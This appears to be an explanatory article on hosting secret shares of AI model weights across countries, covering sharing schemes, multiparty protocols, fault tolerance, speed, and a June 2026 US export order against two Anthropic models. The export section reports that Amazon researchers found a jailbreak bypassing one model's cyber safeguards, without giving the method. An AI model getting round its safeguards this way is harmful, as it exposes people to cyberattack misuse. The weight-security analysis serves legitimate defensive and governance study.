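# Hosting shares of an AI model's weights in several countries: sanctions, cut-offs and wartime seizure

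## How a model's weights can be split among servers in several countries

Hosting shares of an AI model's weights in several countries is a proposed way to run the model on machines that its developer does not fully trust. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that a neural network learns during training. To answer a question, a computer converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, through multiplication and addition. Anyone who has all the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model or retrain it for other purposes, and the developer cannot take that copy back. To avoid giving anyone the complete set, the developer can use cryptography to divide the weights into pieces, called weight shares, and place each on a server in a different country. The servers then run the model together by exchanging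 messages, without ever assembling the weights. Running a trained model is called inference, and this method is called secret-shared inference.

The usual alternative to splitting the weights is to put the whole model in one data centre, which requires a lot of trust in whoever runs it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counts weights among a provider's most valuable assets. *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) lists threats to a rented cloud machine: a compromised operating system, an intruder with physical access, and a side channel (a leak through timing, power use or the like). A government also has powers over the cloud company. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists preventing model theft and sharing the governance of models as separate open problems, and splitting the weights is relevant to both. A government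 that takes over one server should get only random numbers, and no country hosting a share should be able to run the model alone.

### Splitting one number

Suppose one weight has the value 7. (Real weights are fractions, which the software first scales up and rounds to whole numbers.) The software uses a fixed number, say 101, and after every calculation keeps only the remainder on dividing by 101. It draws two numbers at random, 58 and 83, and picks a third so that all three sum to 7. The third is 68, since 58 + 83 + 68 = 209 = 2 × 101 + 7. Server A gets 58, server B gets 83 and server C gets 68.

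This is additive sharing. If A and B pool their numbers, they know that the weight is 141 plus C's number, less some multiple of 101. But C's number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the weight is too. A faster computer doesn't help A and B, because their numbers contain no information about the weight.

Additive sharing needs every share to recover a weight. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a scheme that can work with fewer, based on the fact that two points fix a straight line and one point does not. The line crosses the vertical axis at the weight, here 7, and its slope is chosen at random. If the slope is 45, the line is y = 7 + 45x, again keeping only remainders after dividing by 101. Servers A, B and C get the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 52, 97 and 41 (142 minus 101). A and B together can subtract 52 from 97 to find the slope, then subtract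 the slope from 52 to get 7. Any other pair can also recover the weight. A alone cannot, because 101 possible lines pass through its single point, one for each possible weight.

The number of shares, n, is 3 in both examples. The privacy threshold, t, is the largest number of shares that together reveal nothing about the weights, which is 2 in the additive example and 1 for the line. The reconstruction threshold, k, is the number of shares that suffices to recover the weights. It is one more than t, so it is 3 in the additive example and 2 for the line. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that one can get a larger t by replacing the line with a polynomial of degree t (a curve with powers of x up to xᵗ), and that any t + 1 points on the curve are enough to recover the secret.

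The weights are split into n shares, and any k of them are enough to recover the weights. If k equals n, any host can prevent recovery by withholding its share. With five shares and k = 3, two can be lost and two of the remaining three exposed to an adversary, and the owner can still recover the weights while the adversary cannot. Shamir had this kind of resilience in mind for stored cryptographic keys. Running a model on the shares can take more servers than recovering the weights, so the number needed to run it, the operating quorum m, is defined separately from k.

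### Calculating with shares

The servers can do some of the calculation without sending each other messages. Suppose they also hold shares of 5, a number derived from a user's prompt: 90, 30 and 87, which sum to 207 and leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 101. Each server adds its two shares and keeps the remainder. The results are 47, 12 and 54, which sum to 113 and leave a remainder of 12, the sum of 7 and 5. To multiply a shared number by a publicly known one, such as 3, each server triples its own share.

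Multiplying two shared numbers is harder. The product of 58 + 83 + 68 and 90 + 30 + 87 has nine terms, including 58 × 30, where A holds the 58 and B holds the 30. If the servers sent each other their numbers, they could soon work out the secret.

The usual remedy dates from 1991, when Beaver, in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*, replaced each secret multiplication with a step in which the servers only reconstruct certain shared values. Before any prompt arrives, someone prepares a "Beaver triple": two random numbers a and b, and their product c. The servers receive shares of all three and know none of them. Say a = 20 and b = 90, so that c is 1800, remainder 83. To multiply the weight x = 7 by the input y = 5:

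1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
2. The servers send each other the results and add them up. Everyone learns that x − a is 88 and y − b is 16 (−13 and −85, with 101 added). Because a and b are random, these two numbers disclose nothing about x or y.
3. Each server computes its share of c + 88b + 16a, which takes only adding and scaling, and one server adds 88 × 16.

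The shares now sum to 83 + 42 + 17 + 95 = 237, which leaves a remainder of 35, the product of 7 and 5. In practice the servers do this for whole tables of numbers at once, so one exchange covers a large batch of multiplications.

Each mask, the random number that hides a value, can safely be used only once. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) points out that if one mask hid two values, subtracting the published results would reveal the difference between them. A large model therefore uses a great deal of random material, which the servers can generate jointly or get from a separate dealer. The dealer has to be trustworthy, because anyone who knows a mask and sees the published result can work out the hidden value. The developer is the natural candidate, but its own government could then stop the service by stopping the supply.

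A language model also needs functions that are neither sums nor products, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. The servers approximate these with long chains of comparisons and multiplications, most of which require them to exchange messages. Such functions take over 77% of running time, according to a figure cited in *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026).

### What a server holds, and who controls it

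*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-server system that ran LLaMA-7B, a model with about seven billion weights. The system starts from additive sharing and gives each server two of the three numbers. In the example above, A would hold 58 and 83, B would hold 83 and 68, and C would hold 68 and 58. Any two servers can then recover the weight, so k is 2. The software stores each number in eight bytes, so the share on each server takes up roughly 110 gigabytes, compared with about 14 for an ordinary copy at two bytes per weight. A server in such an arrangement physically holds these random-looking numbers, along with shares of prompts and intermediate results, random material for the masks, and usually a readable program that lays out the model's structure.

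Dong and colleagues treat the model's owner, the client and the computing servers as separate roles. Zhou and colleagues likewise sort AI services by which party controls which layer. Servers abroad also need to be sorted by which governments have power over them. If a Japanese company owns a machine that a Dutch company operates in a Brazilian data centre, Japan can give orders to the owner, the Netherlands can give orders to the operator, and Brazil, the host state, can send officers into the data centre. The developer's home state, whose law governs the developer, may be a fourth state with power over the machine. Servers in three countries may also all have owners in one country, whose government then has power over all three, so being in different countries is poor evidence that servers are independent.

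PUMA is secure against one server that snoops but otherwise follows the protocol. Officials who take over a host, however, may well install altered software that departs from it. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found that 55 assume an adversary that follows the protocol, while only four assume one that does not. Splitting the weights also does not stop customers from learning from the model's answers, which they have to see. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that recovered one layer of OpenAI production models through the public interface for under $20.

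### Speed in late 2026

PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. With an eight-token prompt, the measured time was 200 seconds, and the servers exchanged 1.8 gigabytes. A message took 0.1 milliseconds to travel between two servers and back, so the servers were in effect very close together.

Three years later, the models in these experiments are barely larger. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set by the SIGMA system in 2024, while ordinary public models have passed a trillion. They also fitted cost curves to published measurements and extended them to larger models. An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token, and protection makes this 1,000 to 100,000 times longer. The table gives their times per token for SIGMA,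 PUMA and BumbleBee. The PUMA times are for the second token, which comes faster than the first. BumbleBee is a two-party system that also uses homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating directly on encrypted numbers.

| System | Measured, 7–13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (two servers and a dealer; time to prepare random material left out) | 23–38 seconds | about 115 seconds | about 384 seconds |
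| PUMA (three servers) | 164 seconds | about 27 minutes | about 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee (two parties) | 832 seconds | about 2.3 hours | about 13 hours |

The right-hand columns extrapolate to models five and 31 times as large as the largest in the data, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude. SIGMA's figures also make it look better than it is. At 70 billion weights, each query would use up about 1.4 terabytes of prepared keys, which take about 20 minutes to move over a fast local network.

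Newer results are faster, but mostly for easier problems. Ma and colleagues ran smaller language models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA. Even if that full speedup carried over to a model with 70 billion weights, each token would still take well over a minute, and by default their system treats the weights as public and hides only the prompt. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) reports under 10 milliseconds per prediction, but for a small model with public weights. Public weights greatly reduce the work because each server can multiply its share of a secret input by them without communicating with the others. A developer who wants to hide the weights from the hosts cannot use that shortcut. *PermLLM* (2024) achieves inference within three seconds over a wide-area network, according to its title, but Das and colleagues report severe attacks since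 then on schemes that shuffle values, including one that recovered weights.

Putting the servers far apart slows the calculation further. Tang and colleagues measured a delay of almost 35 milliseconds between Southern California and Seattle, which recurs with every round of messages. A calculation with 1,000 successive rounds would spend about 35 seconds waiting, compared with a tenth of a second on PUMA's network. The servers also have to exchange a lot of data. At 70 billion weights, the three systems in the table would move 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which takes 24 to 77 minutes at 100 megabits a second. A line a hundred times faster would cut that to between 14 and 46 seconds, but no line can remove the delay caused by distance. The number of parties seems to be less of an obstacle. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) covers tests with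 11 to 63 parties, though on neural networks in general. For now the technique might suit a small model or a rare and valuable query, but not a service like a chatbot. No frontier model is publicly known to run this way across borders, so evidence of how states would treat one has to come from what they have done to ordinary data centres, cloud services and technology companies.

### Halt and leak

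A state can harm such an arrangement by causing a halt or a leak. In a halt, inference stops because fewer than m servers take part, whether or not anyone has learned anything about the weights. In a leak, one party obtains k or more compatible shares and can recover the weights. Shares can be incompatible because the hosts can re-randomise them, after which old shares no longer work with new ones. Users notice a halt at once, and it ends when enough servers come back, whereas a leak may go unnoticed for years and cannot be undone. Raising k makes a leak harder but requires more servers to stay available.

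Four kinds of shock can cause these harms. The mildest physically is an order or sanction that forbids a company to serve a customer or deal with a partner. The servers keep running and the shares stay where they are, but the service halts if too few servers may lawfully take part. A lost connection, from a cut cable or a missile strike on a data centre, can also halt the service, but it involves no legal act and gives no one access to a share. Emergency control is more dangerous. A government that takes charge of a host company can tell its staff to switch a server off, or to leave it running and secretly copy the share. If the company runs k of the servers, copying their shares leaks the whole model. Seizure takes the machine itself, so the service loses a server and the state gains a share. With three servers and k = 2, that state then needs only one more share to obtain the whole model.

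## What happens to the computation when one server is lost

When a state takes one of three servers, the other two still hold enough shares to recover the weights if k, the number of shares needed to do so, is 2. On a system like PUMA the model stops anyway, because all three servers have to take part in every secret multiplication. The operating quorum, m, is the smallest number of servers that must be online and cooperating for inference to continue, and it can be larger than k. An arrangement of n servers can lose n − m of them and still run the model.

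The quorum m cannot be smaller than k, because fewer than k shares contain no information about the weights. If any t servers together learn nothing about the weights, then any n − t hosts can stop the model by leaving, because the remaining t servers cannot run it. How far m exceeds k depends on the method the servers use for multiplication.

### Additive sharing

With additive sharing, m, k and n are equal. In the n-server protocol that Tang and colleagues describe, every server broadcasts masked values at every matrix multiplication, and no server can continue until all the broadcasts have arrived. The weights stay secret as long as at least one host remains uncompromised, and no scheme can do better. But any host state can halt inference on its own, so a developer who spreads the model over ten countries gives each of the ten governments that power.

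The weights can also be lost permanently if the missing server held the only copy of its share, because the remaining shares are just random numbers without it. The developer can guard against this by keeping an ordinary copy of the weights and splitting it again. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar approach in a system that audits secret-shared models, where the model's owner keeps it in readable form to avoid storing shares for years and moving them to new servers. However, keeping such a copy leaves the complete weights within reach of the home state.

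### Shamir sharing and the doubled degree

Shamir's scheme lets the developer set k below n, so losing a share need not prevent recovery, but multiplying two shared values raises the number of shares needed. In the earlier example, servers A, B and C held 52, 97 and 41, which are points on the line 7 + 45x. Suppose they also hold shares of the prompt value 5, which are 15, 25 and 35 on the line 5 + 10x. Each server multiplies its two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, which gives 73, 1 and 21. These are shares of the correct product, 35, but they lie on a curve because multiplying two lines produces an x² term. Three points are needed to determine that curve, so all three servers are needed to recover the product. If C were lost and A and B fitted a straight line through their two points, they would get 44 instead of 35.

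In general, multiplying two curves of degree t gives a curve of degree 2t, which takes 2t + 1 shares to determine. Another multiplication would double the degree again, so the servers have to reduce it to t after each one. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The servers prepare two sets of shares of a random number r, one on a curve of degree 2t and one on a curve of degree t. Each server adds its degree-2t share of r to its share of the product and sends the sum to one chosen server. That server recovers the product plus r, which reveals nothing about the product, and deals out new shares of this sum on a curve of degree t. Each server then subtracts its degree-t share of r.

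With five servers and t = 2, any three can recover the weights, but the method above needs all five (2t + 1) for each multiplication. One host can therefore halt inference, even though the other four hold more than enough shares to rebuild the model. Inference would need six servers to survive one loss and seven to survive two.

Beaver triples avoid this problem. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal x − a and y − b. Subtraction does not raise the degree, so three of the five shares are enough to reveal each difference. In the remaining steps, the servers only add and scale. With a stock of triples prepared in advance, m falls from 5 to 3 and the model can keep running after the loss of any two servers, at least if the others follow the protocol.

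Making a triple is itself a secret multiplication, which needs all five servers or a dealer. After a loss, the remaining servers depend on the triples they have already stored. When those run out, they need the missing hosts back, a dealer, or a slower protocol that works without a majority of the original group. A government could therefore still end the service by cutting off one host and waiting. The stored triples also take up a lot of space. If they needed as much room as SIGMA's prepared keys, a reserve for 1,000 queries to a model with 70 billion weights would fill 1.4 petabytes.

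Faster versions can increase the number of servers that must stay available. Zhang and colleagues put several numbers on one curve, which made their system up to 1.8 times as fast overall as an earlier one. But a curve that hides two numbers from any two hosts must have degree 3. Recovering the numbers then takes four shares instead of the usual three, and multiplication takes seven servers.

### Three servers with two pieces each

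PUMA gives each server two of three additive pieces, a method called replicated sharing. In the earlier example, the pieces of the weight were 58, 83 and 68, and C held the first and third. Suppose the prompt value 5 is split into 90, 30 and 87, and the servers hold these pieces in the same pattern. The product of the weight and the prompt value has nine terms, and for each term at least one server holds both factors. The servers can therefore calculate all nine without triples, then exchange masked results so that each again holds two pieces.

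If C leaves, no remaining server can calculate 58 × 87 or 68 × 90, because only C held both the first and third pieces. The protocol stops, so m is 3 although k is 2.

However, A and B still have all three pieces between them and can restart. *Fantastic Four* (Dalskov, Escudero and Keller, 2021) describes a conversion that needs no messages. A adds 58 and 83, which leaves a remainder of 40, and B keeps 68. Since 40 + 68 leaves 7, the two now hold ordinary additive shares and can run a two-server protocol. That protocol needs triples, which the three-server protocol never used. Without a dealer to supply them, the two servers have to use slower cryptography. In timings collected by Das and colleagues, the two-party system BumbleBee took about five times as long per token as PUMA.

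After the restart, neither A nor B can read the weights alone, just as before, but there is no longer a spare server. If B is also lost, the model halts, and A's pieces are not enough to rebuild it. The state that took C still holds 68, and adding A's 40 to it gives back the weight. Until the hosts re-randomise their shares, that state needs only one more server to recover the weights.

Some three-server systems divide the work unequally. In Trio, which Tang and colleagues used in their tests, one server prepares random material and the other two carry out the live matrix multiplications. If the first server is lost, the other two can continue until the prepared material runs out, but losing either of those two stops the multiplications at once. The developer of such a system would want them in the countries least likely to interfere.

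### Silence and false messages

The cases so far assume that the lost server stops responding, as it would if officials unplugged it. A government can also order the operator to keep the server running and send false numbers. In the basic additive protocol, if a server adds 10 to its share of the answer, the result changes from 35 to 45, and neither the client nor the other servers can detect the change. PUMA does not protect against this tampering.

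False shares are harder to overcome than missing ones. With five Shamir shares and t = 2, any three correct shares determine the curve, so recovery still works if two servers send nothing. If one server sends a false share, the other four points still lie on the true curve, and no false curve of degree 2 can pass through more than three of the five, so the servers can correct the error. Two hosts acting together, however, can choose false shares so that a wrong curve passes through four points while the true one passes through only three. The other hosts can then detect an error but can't tell which shares are correct.

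Early protocols tolerated t lying servers out of n only if 3t < n, so five servers could withstand one lying server. In *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors*, Beaver raised the limit to 2t < n, which lets five servers withstand two. The servers prove facts about their shares without revealing them, on a network where every server receives the same broadcast.

Cryptographers distinguish three levels of protection against servers that misbehave, which Koti, Pancholi and colleagues (2020), in *SWIFT*, define as follows:

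- Under security with abort, a misbehaving server can make the others stop, and may be the only one to learn the result.
- Under fairness, either everyone learns the result or nobody does.
- Under guaranteed output delivery, also called robustness, everyone who should get the result does, whatever the misbehaving server does.

Fairness among the hosts, meaning that either all of them get the result or none do, matters little for a hosted model because the result goes to the client. A client who gets no answer is no better off because the hosts got none either. It matters more whether a single host can abort the protocol. Identifiable abort, which Lycklama and colleagues use in their audits, is an intermediate option. A host state could still halt the model, but the other participants would learn who had done it.

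### Guaranteeing an answer with three or four servers

SWIFT guarantees an answer from three or four servers if at most one misbehaves. It arranges the calculation so that two servers know any number that a third needs. One sends the number and the other sends a hash, a short fingerprint of it, and the receiver checks that they match. If they don't, or if one sender is silent, the servers broadcast complaints and use them to identify a server that must be honest. For example, if server A reports that server B sent nothing, either A's complaint is false or B has failed. Since at most one server misbehaves, server C must be honest. The others send C their shares, which lets C read both the model and the prompt and finish the calculation.

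This gets the client an answer but gives one host all the weights. An order that merely switches off one server would put a complete copy of the model on a machine in another country. Worse, a state that controls A can choose whether B or C gets the copy by accusing the other one.

The standard definition of security does not count it as a breach when an honest server learns the secrets, because it protects them only from the misbehaving server. Dalskov and colleagues object that users expect privacy from all the hosts, and propose a stricter requirement, private robustness, in which no host ever receives the secrets. Koti and colleagues reply in the SWIFT paper that this gains nothing, because a misbehaving server could always send its own share to an honest one, which would then hold two shares and could recover everything. *MPCLeague* (2021), a thesis on protocols of this kind, also treats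 the two security models as equivalent. Dalskov and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that honest servers discard messages the protocol did not call for, and concede that this makes their security model weaker than the strictest one in the literature. The difference is still substantial for hosting weights, because a host that follows the rules under SWIFT ends up with all the weights, which its government can then seize, while under private robustness it would have to break the rules to get them.

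*Fantastic Four* achieves private robustness by dropping servers. It splits each number into four pieces and gives each server all but one, so any two servers can recover the number and t is 1. Three servers know each piece, which again allows one to check what another sends. Suppose a check fails and the servers narrow the fault down to George or Frida:

1. They exclude one of the two, say George, without knowing whether George is to blame.
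2. The other three add some of their pieces together, which turns four-server shares into three-server shares without any messages, and repeat the part of the calculation that failed.
3. If another check fails, Frida must be the culprit. The servers exclude Frida, and the last two convert their shares again and finish as a pair. George, now cleared, can return to supply triples.

If the checks point to a single server from the start, the other three drop it and switch to a more efficient protocol that assumes the remaining servers behave honestly. A plain shutdown is thus easier to handle than a dispute. But the more efficient protocol assumes that only one host is hostile. If a second state might also interfere, the remaining three should keep checking each other.

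### What the guarantee costs

Robustness adds very little traffic while no server misbehaves. In the comparison that Koti and colleagues give for SWIFT, three servers send six numbers per multiplication, including preparation. A protocol that is only fair also requires six, while an abort-only protocol requires three. With four servers, robustness adds almost no traffic over fairness. *Tetrad* (Koti, Patra and colleagues, 2022) puts the increase at 0.027 bits per multiplication, on top of about 320 bits, in a calculation with about a million multiplications.

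The same paper reports timings from a setup close to a cross-border arrangement, with servers in Australia, South Asia, South-East Asia and Western Europe and round trips of 62 to 275 milliseconds. The test model was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The live part of one query took 13.1 seconds with the robust four-server SWIFT, 12.7 seconds with the cheaper of two fair versions of Tetrad, and 7.9 seconds with the faster one. Trident, an older fair protocol, took 47 seconds. Two of Tetrad's four servers do most of the live work, and they could be placed in the two locations with the quickest connection. A language model with 70 billion weights is about 500 times as large as VGG16, so these timings are useful for comparing the protocols but do not predict a chatbot's speed.

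Dalskov and colleagues timed only versions that abort after a fault, because how long a run that recovers takes depends on what the misbehaving server does. Their timings still indicate how much slower the service becomes after it drops a server. Classifying one image with the ResNet-50 network took 4.7 seconds with three servers that trusted each other, 7.8 seconds with four that checked each other, and 82.5 seconds with three that checked each other. Dropping from four servers to three after a dispute would therefore leave the model running at about a tenth of its former speed. SWIFT and Tetrad avoid this slowdown by handing the secrets to one server, which a developer of valuable weights is trying to prevent.

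These protocols also assume that messages arrive within a known time, so a slow or broken connection can look like a hostile server. The 2026 Gulf war shows that this is a practical problem. Brüggemann and Schneider (2026), in *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, found that one cheating server could extract secret values from Trident and Fantastic Four as originally specified. The servers postponed their consistency checks to save messages, and the late checks leaked information. The specification of SWIFT left room for a similar attack. Most of the repairs add little overhead, but the overhead for the robust version of Fantastic Four grows with the number of successive steps, and a language model has a great many. A real deployment of any of these protocols would have to include the repairs, which the published timings leave out.

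### Why a dishonest majority rules out the guarantee

All the guarantees above need an honest majority, where fewer than half the servers misbehave. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that better engineering cannot remove this condition.

Cleve considered two computers that try to agree on a random bit by exchanging messages over r rounds. At each point, each computer has a default bit, which it would output if the other quit. Before the first message, the two defaults are independent, so they cannot reliably match unless they are predictable. They must match after the last message, so the probability that they match has to grow by something like 1/r in an average round.

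A cheating computer can exploit that growth to bias the result towards 0. It sends only correct messages until a chosen round, when it works out its own default bit. If the bit is 1, it quits at once. If the bit is 0, it first sends one more correct message, which pulls the other computer's default towards 0. Cleve showed that some strategy of this kind shifts the other computer's output by at least ε/(4r + 1), where r is the number of rounds and ½ + ε is the probability that the two agree when neither cheats. If they always agree and there are 100 rounds, the shift is at least 1 in 802. Cleve extended the result to larger groups by splitting the group in two and having each computer simulate one half.

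Cleve's proof that servers cannot be guaranteed a fair coin toss once half of them may be faulty also means that no protocol can guarantee the output of every calculation under those conditions. If one could, the servers could toss a fair coin by each submitting a random bit and using the protocol to compute whether the number of ones was odd.

For hosted weights, losing shares is a more serious problem than bias. A shift of 1 in 802 would not matter to a chatbot operator, and Cleve also gave a two-computer protocol whose bias shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Protocols built to withstand a dishonest majority usually keep the secret from any n − 1 servers, so any one participant can stop the computation by leaving, because the rest hold too few shares to continue. A smaller t helps only partly. With five servers and t = 3, the four left after one departure still hold enough shares to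 recover the weights, but any two hosts can stop the model by leaving together.

The table compares the main families. For the last two, m assumes that at most one server misbehaves.

| Family | t | k | m | Effect of losing one server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, n servers | n − 1 | n | n | Inference halts. If no other copy of the lost share exists, the remaining shares are useless. |
| Shamir, five servers, classical multiplication | 2 | 3 | 5 | Inference halts, but any three of the remaining four can recover the weights. |
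| Shamir, five servers, prepared triples | 2 | 3 | 3 | Inference continues until the triples run out. |
| Replicated, three servers | 1 | 2 | 3 | Inference halts. The other two can restart as a pair if they can get triples. |
| SWIFT, three or four servers | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3, or 3 of 4 | The client gets an answer, but one remaining host receives the readable weights. |
| Fantastic Four with private robustness | 1 | 2 | 3 of 4 | Inference continues on three servers, about ten times as slowly if they must keep checking each other. |

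## The American export order that switched off two Anthropic models in June 2026

A government can halt a model without touching the servers that run it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Within hours, Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

### The order and the shutdown

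Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect at once. It came with a threat of prosecution, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so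 it cut off American customers too.

The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In his account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the order was a reluctant last resort. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

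Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. It later found that less capable models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every other model that Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that the company never refused to fix anything. The two sides still disagree on that point. But Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter before it went out, and said that no such review was required.

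Access came back in stages, starting with US institutions. On 26 June, Commerce dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

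The Commerce Department can also get much the same result without an order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small set of approved customers because the government had asked it to.

### The legal instrument

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An "is informed" letter is a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to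 the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but had never sent one this broad.

Commerce cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia is unacceptable. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreign person in every country.

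The order could apply inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's home country. A French engineer without permanent residence who works in San Francisco is a foreign person.

Rozenshtein writes that such an order might control the weights, certain outputs, or any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees.

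It is less clear that the order targeted the models' outputs. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for a cyberattack. But the letter named the two models without specifying which outputs or controlled items were at issue, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

A control on any access to a model has the weakest legal basis. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. The Harvard essay replies that someone can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. An Anthropic customer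 with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

Splitting the weights does not protect a developer from a control on access, because customers still get answers from the model. It may even weaken the developer's legal position. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Anthropic's weights had stayed in the United States and only access to them crossed borders. A developer who sends shares of the weights abroad gives Commerce a more conventional export to control, unless a share does not count as the weights.

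### Does one share count as the weights?

A developer could argue that it does not, since a single share contains no information about the weights if k is at least 2. If technology means information necessary for some purpose, a share is not technology, because alone it is only random numbers. BIS (2016) took a similar view of releases when it revised its definitions, saying that a foreign person's theoretical or potential access is not a release because nothing has been revealed.

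But BIS treats release and export as separate concepts, and an export can be any transmission out of the country. Encrypted files are also unreadable on their own, yet BIS still saw a need to exempt them. Splitting a weight into two additive shares is equivalent to encrypting it. If the shares of the weight 7 are 58 and 50, which sum to 108, or 7 after subtracting 101, then 58 can be called a key and 50 the weight encrypted with it. It would therefore be risky for a developer to assume that a share falls outside export law altogether, and safer to check whether it meets the conditions for encrypted data.

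Refreshing the shares, which re-randomises them without changing the weights, is easier to defend. The servers could agree to add 30 to the first share and 71 to the second, which cancel out because 30 + 71 = 101. The shares become 88 and 20, which still sum to 108. The only number that must cross the border is 30 or 71, and neither was computed from the weights. Commerce could object that the number's only purpose is to maintain a share abroad. If it won that argument, a letter like the one of 12 June would stop the home server from taking part in refreshes as well as inference. Without refreshes, shares that a thief had already copied would stay usable for longer.

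### The exemption for encrypted data

Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it. It must stay encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may get the means of decrypting it.
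- The encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successor, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

A commercial model is presumably unclassified, and the developer can choose where the servers are. Secret sharing should also be effective enough, since no amount of computing power can recover a weight from too few shares. BIS accepts alternatives to the federal standard but makes the exporter responsible for ensuring that they work as well, so the developer would have to be ready to show that secret sharing does.

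End-to-end encryption is the difficult condition. The rule allows the sender and the recipient to be the same person, so a developer who stores one share abroad and keeps the others at home is much like a company that keeps an encrypted backup in a foreign data centre. The foreign host is a third party, but it cannot decrypt anything.

Running the model is harder to fit under the rule, which mentions only sending, taking and storing. The developer can point out that the weights stay hidden throughout. BIS explained in 2016 that data may move between parts of a cloud service in different countries if the sender encrypts it before it crosses a border. The masked values that servers exchange during inference arguably meet that test, but the answer sent to the customer does not, because the customer must be able to read it. An order against outputs or access would therefore still apply.

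The exemption becomes much weaker once foreign hosts hold k shares between them. If one company runs all those servers, it has the means of decryption and the condition fails. If separate companies run them, the developer can argue that no single third party can decrypt the weights. Commerce can reply that each host holds part of what unlocks the others' shares, and that the developer supplied every part. BIS also requires a licence to hand over "access information", such as a decryption key, if the sender knows this will lead to an unlicensed release. A developer who expects the hosts to keep their shares apart has no such knowledge. Hosts that did pool their shares would need a licence even if they did not know that what they obtained was controlled, because BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) applies to anyone who causes a release.

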